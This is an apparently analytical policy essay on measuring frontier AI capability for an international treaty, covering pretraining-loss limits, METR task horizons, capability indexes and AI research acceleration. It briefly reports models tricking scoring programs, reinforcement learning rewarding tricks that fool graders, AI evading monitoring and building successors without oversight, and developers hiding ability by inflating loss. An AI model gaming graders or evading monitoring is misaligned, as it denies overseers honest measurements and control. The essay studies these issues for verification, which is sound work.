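The second difficulty is that a negotiator who proposes a loss of 0.70 as the trigger cannot say what it would prevent. This is obvious from OpenAI's own chart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

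The floor, or lowest possible loss, matters because no model can predict text perfectly. For example, two programmers may give the same variable different names, and the code so far doesn't reveal which name comes next. If the floor for the test text is 0.50, cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same cut removes 55%, which would be a far greater achievement and perhaps far more dangerous. States that agreed on a limit of 0.70 could therefore still disagree about how large an improvement they were allowing.

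### Why OpenAI's curve bent in 2026

Negotiators would also want to know how soon a developer will reach a proposed trigger, but OpenAI's figures show no steady trend from which to predict this. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

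Part of the bend could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because OpenAI tested on code while its recent models trained more heavily on code. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. It changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes an artefact as possible but unlikely. Ivanov's study of open-weight models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence on the point about code. It found that losses on web pages, on code and on a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly.

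The bend could also be real but temporary. The pseudonymous gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, using ordinary research results and chips that it could not use earlier. The average rate of improvement since GPT-4 gives this some support. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If the model at 0.76 was ready around September 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year between the two, which is twice METR's earlier rate rather than seven times.

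The choice of trend affects whether a treaty could take effect in time. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at 0.156 a year, 17 months at 0.043 and 2.7 years at 0.022. MIRI expected its own draft agreement to need a year or two to come into effect, so at the fastest rate developers would pass the trigger before then.

Anthropic's figures fit the catching-up account fairly well. Its loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If better methods had sped up everyone's pretraining equally, the change should look more similar at the two companies. But the companies used different test texts, so this comparison is weak evidence.

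Another puzzle is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index, which each combine many benchmarks into one score, show no bend. In a research note of December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long output. According to Techkoll, progress in using many tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models. An index that lets a model write as much as it needs would reflect both skills. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, the steady indexes and the bent curve are both accurate, and a state that tracked only one of them would misjudge its rival's progress.

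### Progress that leaves the loss unchanged

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) describes three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress because it rewards whatever earns a high score, including tricks that fool the grader.

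OpenAI's own models illustrate the first drawback best. The index scores below are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher in ability than GPT-4o, but their losses differ by only 0.002, about one month's progress at the pre-2026 rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A treaty that forbade any loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3.

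Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but otherwise done little to slow OpenAI until 2026.

To estimate how much a limit would slow progress, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with loss held constant. On these figures, a ten-point gain would take 17 months under a limit instead of nine.

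Halving the pace of progress would help a government that needs time. But the developers of these models were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a limit, they would put more money and talent into post-training, which would probably then improve faster. Ivanov treats his estimate as the most that a limit could achieve, and is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

Kaplan would therefore combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He chose them with one danger in mind, AI that builds its own successors without human oversight. Anthropic says it will share such data with OpenAI and others. A rival state has somewhat different worries. An AI that evades monitoring endangers everyone, but one that obeys its makers perfectly could be worse for a country they regard as an enemy. Overall ability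 and the pace of AI research are more useful measures for that country.

### Gaming the score

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed assessment of the proposal. Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version, in which developers train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least a few months. One of their worries is that developers could game this limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable.

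An inspector would notice an infinite loss but might miss a smaller increase. Suppose a common symbol makes up one in every hundred tokens, and the developer trains the model to assign that symbol a probability 22,000 times too low. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, which adds 0.10 to the average over all tokens. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.80. The model loses only the use of that symbol, which a little further training could restore.

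Companies normally want their models to look better than they are, but a developer cheating on a loss limit would want its model to look worse. Larsen and colleagues think the limit would need either developers who act in good faith or competent auditors who read the training code and data. The auditors might also train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain ambiguous, because a developer might have honest reasons to switch from training models to predict the next token to having them predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps, which could worsen the score.

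Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, expects developers to find it easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately raising the loss on a known text would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. Both may be right, since ordinary commercial pressure would probably not distort the loss much, but a state intent on deception could.

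### Overhang

A limit also allows unused progress, called overhang, to build up, and a state could use it quickly when the limit ends or when the state decides to break the limit. A compute limit creates an overhang of chips, since developers can keep buying hardware that they are not allowed to use for a large run. They can still use better methods in the runs that the limit allows. A loss limit creates an overhang of both chips and methods. Better methods let a developer reach the permitted loss with less compute, but the developer may not go below it.

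Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and a state's stock of chips doubles each year. After two years under a loss limit, the state could use methods nine times as efficient on four times as many chips, so its first unrestricted run could have 36 times the effective compute of the last one before the limit. A rival that had kept the agreement and invested less in research would have very little time to respond. The discoveries could also leak. Stein-Perlman expects China to steal the methods that American companies have stored up, which would probably end an American slowdown abruptly.

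Larsen and colleagues accept that this is a serious drawback, but note that almost every way of slowing AI has it too. Companies that delay releasing their models build up unreleased ability, and those that move chips from research to other work can move them back. Pachocki's version creates slightly less overhang than a limit on all abilities would, because post-training can continue. Larsen and colleagues would favour a loss limit much more if developers also restricted research into better pretraining. MIRI's draft comes close to this by banning such research.

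Allowing post-training to continue is also a weakness. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build smarter AIs despite the limit. This would defeat the limit's purpose for a state that fears its rival's lead, because the rival could reach the AGI threshold without violating the agreement.

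They still conclude that the proposal would do more good than harm. An overhang is a net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and if developers lift the limit gradually, there may be no burst. Auditors would probably catch the crudest gaming, and developers could then amend the standard. A limit that covers only pretraining is incomplete, but it could make further limits easier to agree on. The authors also want "a reasonable third party" to adjudicate, because Pachocki doesn't name anyone to do it.

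This reasoning is sounder for companies than for rival states. A company that loses six months to a competitor can usually recover, but a state might not recover if it keeps to a flawed agreement while its rival exploits the flaws. States would also find it harder to amend the standard, because each correction would favour one of them. And both Washington and Beijing would have to let the third party read their training code.

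### Comparing models that split text differently

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, each easier on average, so the loss per token is lower. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy.

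They are right about the arithmetic. If a model splits a text of *B* bytes into *T* tokens with an average loss of *L* nats, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times T}{B \times \ln 2}.$$

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns nats into bits. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes and two models:

| | Tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Total (nats) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 1.00 | 250 | 0.361 |
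| Model B | 200 | 1.20 | 240 | 0.346 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B predicts the passage better because it needs fewer bits in total. A treaty with a limit of 1.10 nats per token would ban Model A and allow the better predictor, Model B. It would also give developers a reason to switch to longer tokens. A limit in bits per byte removes that loophole, as long as everyone uses the same passage. Scores on a Chinese text and an English one would not be comparable, because in the most common text encoding a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

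Choosing the passage is harder than converting the units. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on a fixed text because the models had trained on different data, and a text that resembles one model's training data favours that model. A test made of American code would make a Chinese model look less able than it is, which would benefit China under a limit. Ivanov's scores agreed closely on broad mixtures of text, but not always so closely on his individual collections. The parties would therefore do better with a broad mixture in both languages than with a single source such as OpenAI's code.

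### What states would need that companies do not

American companies can begin by publishing loss curves, each measured on the company's own private code, since outsiders can at least compare how fast the curves fall. The companies also work under the same courts, and those that signed the White House Accord have promised to admit outside auditors. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Altman's hope that discussing loss would further the Accord's aims. Two rival states would need more than these arrangements to make a limit meaningful.

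The two governments would need a shared test text that neither side's developers had seen, because a host that knew the text could train its model to predict it badly and so stay above the limit. The text would also have to be newer than the models' training data, as Ivanov's was, since a model that happened to have been trained on it would look better than it is. Each government might supply half of the text on the day of the test, under procedures that prevent either side from copying the other's material.

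Inspectors would then need access to the base model, meaning the model at the end of pretraining. Developers seldom release this version of their best models. Post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, so inspectors could not test the finished product instead. The host could hand over a weaker model or a copy from partway through training, so inspectors would have to confirm that the host built its products from the model they tested. They could do this with saved copies from the training run, which they would also use to check a compute declaration.

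Even an honest figure gives the host's competitors useful information. Pachocki writes that OpenAI thought carefully before publishing because the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A state's competitor may be considering preventive sabotage. A test that reported only whether the model was above or below the limit would reveal less than an exact loss, though a result below the limit would still make the host's violation public.

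Finally, each state would have to trust that the other was not hiding a better model. A measured loss of 0.80 on a declared model is no evidence against an undeclared one at 0.70, and a model's loss can't be detected from outside the building. Inspectors would have to look for the chips, as under a compute limit, and better training methods make that search harder every year.

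## Measuring the length of tasks AI can complete

OpenAI's o3 predicts text almost as well as GPT-4o but scores far higher on tests of ability, mostly because of its post-training. Inspectors have to test the finished model to measure gains like that. METR, a non-profit, reports the results of such tests as a task horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a professional two hours.

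METR's chart of these horizons now appears regularly in public debate about AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

### How METR arrives at a number of hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven research engineering problems take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.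 A program scores every answer.

Next, METR times skilled contractors as they attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it asks experts to estimate the task's length. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

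Testers then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. They adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, then give the model six independent attempts at each real task, up to a limit on tokens and time. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but they usually take at least a week or two because equipment and tasks break and reviewers have to look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.

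The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *H* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is the slope, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}.$$

When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each time the task doubles in length, the exponent changes by *k* and the chance of success falls. METR chooses the *H* and *k* that best match the model's record of successes and failures, and plots *H* on the chart.

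The task horizon measures difficulty, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A tester can't create a long task by stringing short ones together. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Why a treaty has to name the success rate

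Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the odds have to be four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter. That is a factor of five, which leaves two hours. The same curve gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Task horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
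| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

If a treaty set a trigger of "eight hours" without a success rate, one party could say that a model had passed it and the other could say that the model was far below it. Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. For GPT-5, METR reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

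The right success rate for measuring a task horizon depends on what a state fears. A developer who wants AI to run a power station needs 99% or better, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Someone designing a weapon or a better training method can tolerate far more failures, provided that answers are easy to check. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time.

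Real attempts are less independent than that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ten more attempts would not help on the tasks it always fails. A state worried about weapons or AI research would still have reason to ask for the horizon at a 20% success rate as well as at 50%.

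### How the tests ran out of hard tasks

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the task horizon of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. Across 13 models released since 2019, the longest task horizon had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend, they expected AI to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress then sped up. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four doublings in a year. But the estimate was very rough. Its 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so the doubling time over that year could have been less than two months or more than four months. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

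The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks near the top of the range. If it contained six 30-hour tasks and the slope were 0.6, a model with a horizon of 5.3 hours would solve about one of them on average, a model at 12 hours about two, and a model at 66 hours about four. One lucky success or faulty task can therefore change the estimate a lot. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

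METR had already tried to fix this by enlarging the suite in January 2026 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of its tasks. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

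Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee notes that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. At that minimum rate, timing two successful attempts at each of fifty such tasks would cost $800,000, or $1.6 million if half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the 2025 study.

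A government could easily afford that, but the money would not speed up the measurement, because someone has to spend a year on a year-long task to confirm its length. During that year, the leading AI task horizon would more than triple if it doubled every seven months, or grow eightfold if it doubled every four.

### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Some abilities are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*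 (2026), which gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months.

Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where results may take months.

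These two findings make it hard to choose a treaty trigger. Performance on checkable tasks would keep rising smoothly, and a system might cross a trigger based on it while still being unable to direct a research programme. Testing judgement instead would be closer to measuring what rivals fear, but American and Chinese graders would have to agree on which research ideas were good.

### How a capability index puts different tests on one scale

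Kinniment and colleagues also report an index, the MCI, beside the horizon. An index doesn't need anyone to time a person, so it can use any benchmark on which several models have scores. The best-known one is Epoch AI's ECI. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

This is the same kind of curve as METR's, but it estimates difficulty from the models' own scores instead of human working time. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as some other model links them. Suppose every slope is 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. A later model scores 73% on it, so its ability is 1. The later model also scores 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. The newest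 model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 3, three units above the early model's.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. The highest Chinese score was 145, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. But Qwen3-Max's interval ran from 139.5, about level with DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, to 152.5, above GPT-5.2 from December. On that evidence, China's best model could have been almost a year behind or nearly level.

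An index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distance between them. A rise from 130 to 140 may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. If Epoch stretched the top of its scale, the ranking would stay the same, but progress would seem to have sped up. The same doubt applies to task lengths in hours, since going from one hour to two may be a smaller or larger advance than going from 10 to 20.

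Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task horizons sped up by 40% that October. The two findings support each other less than they seem to, because both measures rely on the kinds of task that developers were training for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the three measures that showed an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

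The weakness matters less for a trigger, which requires only that models be ranked. Two states could name a model that both can run, such as an open-weight one, and agree to declare any model that scores clearly above it. They would still need to agree on the benchmarks, because a state whose models did badly at coding would gain from an index with many coding benchmarks.

### What a horizon in hours leaves out

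Most of METR's tasks involve software, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. Software and machine learning are arguably the right skills to track for a state worried about a runaway research programme, because an AI needs them to improve AI. A state that fears better submarine detection or new pathogens would want separate tests.

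The human timings are less certain than the chart suggests. METR treats each task's length as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error in the timings as large as the normal spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of ten hours could be from about four to 23 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

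Two states could tolerate that kind of error when comparing their models if they used the same tasks and timings, because it would change both results by the same factor. If an American model measured 40 hours and a Chinese one 10, the gap would be two doublings even if the timings were wrong. At one doubling every four to seven months, China would be eight to 14 months behind. The shared error would still affect a trigger set at a fixed number of hours. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the same rates the states would act five to eight months too early or too late.

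The choice of people makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to make some real repairs to METR's own software. The contractors, who first had to learn how the code worked, took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's task lengths are closer to the time a contractor would need, or a new employee in the first week.

#### Horizons inside the companies

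Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most serious objection, that the benchmark tasks are far tidier than real work. He compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. METR had no horizon for many of the newest models, so he used estimates converted from those models' ECI scores. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the internal figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

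Part of that gap may come from the conversion, which extends a trend well past the point where METR's own measurements became unreliable. Some of the rest could arise even if both sets of figures were correct. Suppose 15% of the requests in a real office are impossible, because the data is missing or the idea was wrong. A model then has to succeed at 94% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. With a slope of 0.6, that cuts its 80% horizon by a factor of five. If the company also measures length by how long its own experienced staff would take, the horizon shrinks by perhaps another factor of five to 18. Together, these two effects could account for a 33-fold or 41-fold gap, although nobody has shown that they do.

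Kwa and colleagues tested the point about tidiness by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. Naam's figures suggest that the trend in real work may be slower too, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

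Rival states could exploit this dispute by each picking the number that suited them. A government under suspicion would cite 12 minutes, and its accuser would cite 26.7 hours.

### Two states test one model

A model's horizon also depends on the scaffold and on how much inference compute each attempt may use. METR chooses among several scaffolds by trying them on the practice tasks, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and two honest teams can do it differently.

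A hypothetical treaty sets its trigger at 50% success on tasks that take a person 40 hours, or one working week. State A has built a model, and both states test it on 20 agreed tasks of about that length. State A's testers use a plain scaffold and a limit of five million tokens per attempt. The model solves eight tasks, or 40%. State B's testers allow 50 million tokens and add a tool that lets the model save and reread notes. The model solves the same eight tasks and four more, or 60%.

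With a slope of 0.6, success at 40% puts the horizon 0.68 doublings below 40 hours, and success at 60% puts it 0.68 doublings above:

| | State A's test | State B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per attempt | 5 million | 50 million |
| Tasks solved | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 50% horizon | 25 hours | 64 hours |
| Trigger of 40 hours | Not reached | Passed |

Both states can be truthful when State A reports that its model is well short of the trigger and State B reports that the model is more than 50% past it. They used the same weights, tasks and human timings, but different tools. Luck could also have produced either result. A model with an even chance at each of 20 tasks would solve eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of the different tools.

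If the treaty prescribed one scaffold and one token limit, both sides would get similar readings. Those readings would soon be too low, because engineers keep improving scaffolds and a state that seriously planned to use its model would give it the best one available. A better rule would count the highest result that either side obtained within an agreed budget, after checking for tricks. State A's model would then be over the trigger. Even if State A did not intend to use 50 million tokens on a task, its rival would have to plan for what the model could do.

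The inference budget is hard to choose. A rich state can afford a thousand times more inference than a tester would normally allow, at least for a few important problems. Measuring horizons for the treaty at that budget would be slow and expensive, but measuring them at a lower one would miss some of the danger.

### What a trigger in hours could do for rival states

Hours are easier for a head of government to picture than FLOP, nats or index points. "It can do a week of an engineer's work" needs several qualifications but little explanation. The measure also includes every source of ability, so a state couldn't evade it by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A result can also be short, since a joint test could in principle release only whether a model was above or below 40 hours. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*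 (2026), by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

MIRI objects that any limit on ability is measured too late, and that applies here. Much of the ability may appear only in the last months of post-training, when the state already has weights that it can copy or hide. Negotiators could get some warning from the trend. Going from ten hours to 160 takes four doublings, or 16 to 28 months if task length doubles every four to seven months. But Cotra's forecast for a whole year looked too low within seven weeks, and a trend in public models may not hold for a secret one.

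Nobody has given a convincing reason for choosing any particular duration. A month is a natural candidate because it is long enough for a substantial research experiment, but a model that could carry out any month-long experiment might still be poor at deciding which one to run, as METR's judgement tasks suggest. A model limited to day-long tasks could also be dangerous in a country with enough chips to run a million copies and enough engineers to divide up the work. A horizon, like the published definitions of AGI, describes a single system and does not reflect how many copies are running.

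A shared suite would therefore be more useful for estimating the gap between two rivals than for finding how close either is to the threshold. Even estimating the gap could backfire, since a government that learned it was 14 months behind might think sabotage more urgent. If the gap were two months, both sides would have less reason to fear that the other was about to pull far ahead.

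## Testing whether AI can do AI research

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose that China is six months behind the United States when American AI systems become good enough at AI research to double the pace of American progress. China reaches the same point six months later, and by then the United States has made a year's progress at the old pace. If both carry on at double speed, China is still six months behind on the calendar, but each of those months is worth twice as much:

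$$\text{gap in ability} = \text{lag in time} \times \text{AI research acceleration}$$

AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI progress speeds up because AI does part of the research. Multiplying a lag in months by this factor gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, a six-month lag would become a five-year gap, which might be decisive.

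An AI that does good AI research makes a state's next models better at everything. Other abilities don't feed back in this way. Skill at writing malware, for example, makes a state more dangerous in one field. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that developers already watch for AI research ability, partly because squeezing years of progress into months could have enormous consequences for national security.

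### Why faster researchers may not mean much faster progress

The argument is weakest at the step from faster researchers to faster progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a personal note, Kwa (2026), who led METR's first study of task horizons, used a standard economic formula to estimate that such a gain would multiply a researcher's total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding used to take half of the researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else.

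Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Kwa combines the two with a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$S = U^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

*S* is the speed-up in research, *U* is the gain in a researcher's output, and *K* is the factor by which the computing power for experiments has grown. If the chips stay the same, *K* is one, and researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make research only 1.8 times as fast. *U* would have to be about 3.5 to double the pace. The rule also suggests how much a state could slow a rival by cutting off its chips. A programme that lost half its computing power would keep about 73% of its research speed, as long as the rule holds for a change that large.

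Not all of the eightfold increase in code is probably useful. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. Correcting for the middle of that range brings *U* down to about two. Kwa's colleagues also generate a lot of code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is 2.5, which gives a research speed-up of about 1.7. The speed-up could be higher, because he assumes that AI doesn't help with the half of the job that isn't coding.

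Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that doubling the pace of progress takes a much bigger gain, perhaps tenfold. She gets there in three steps:

- Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods. If each contributes half and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
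- Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and the chips stay the same, researchers have to work at the square of that speed, or four to nine times as fast.
- Researchers find the easy ideas first, so after some months at the faster pace each new idea takes more work. That brings the figure to around ten.

Greenblatt's rule covers the speed of research at one moment. It leaves out the growth of training runs and the exhaustion of easy ideas, and these omissions explain most of the difference between the two calculations. Neither calculation shows that acceleration must stall. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next improvement. Otherwise, a burst of faster progress fades, and a state that started the burst six months early has gained much less than its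 rivals feared.

### How testers compare AI with human researchers

The best-known early test is METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. One was to make a program for a graphics chip run faster, and another was to predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. The humans made 71 eight-hour attempts. An entrant scored zero for returning the starting solution unchanged and one for matching a strong solution that the test's designers had prepared.

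With a total of two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts of which the testers kept the best, the humans scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and one wrote a faster chip program than any of the experts did. But the agents soon stopped improving, while people given more time kept finding better approaches.

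Those agents ran on models from 2024, and the comparison is now out of date. METR included the same seven problems in its task horizon suite, which the best models have nearly saturated. Anthropic has described its in-house tests of AI research as close to saturated too.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, released a harder test called GDPx on November 1, 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and recursive self-improvement, which is AI's ability to develop its own successors. The best model on the day of release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. Models from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including Chinese developers, scored 10.9% or less.

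These scores are averages over all 11 fields, so they are a poor guide to research ability alone. Safety filters also lower the scores, because they stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and the testers mark a refusal as a failure. A rival state would want to know the unfiltered scores, since the government that controls a model can have the filters removed.

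### High scores and weak judgement

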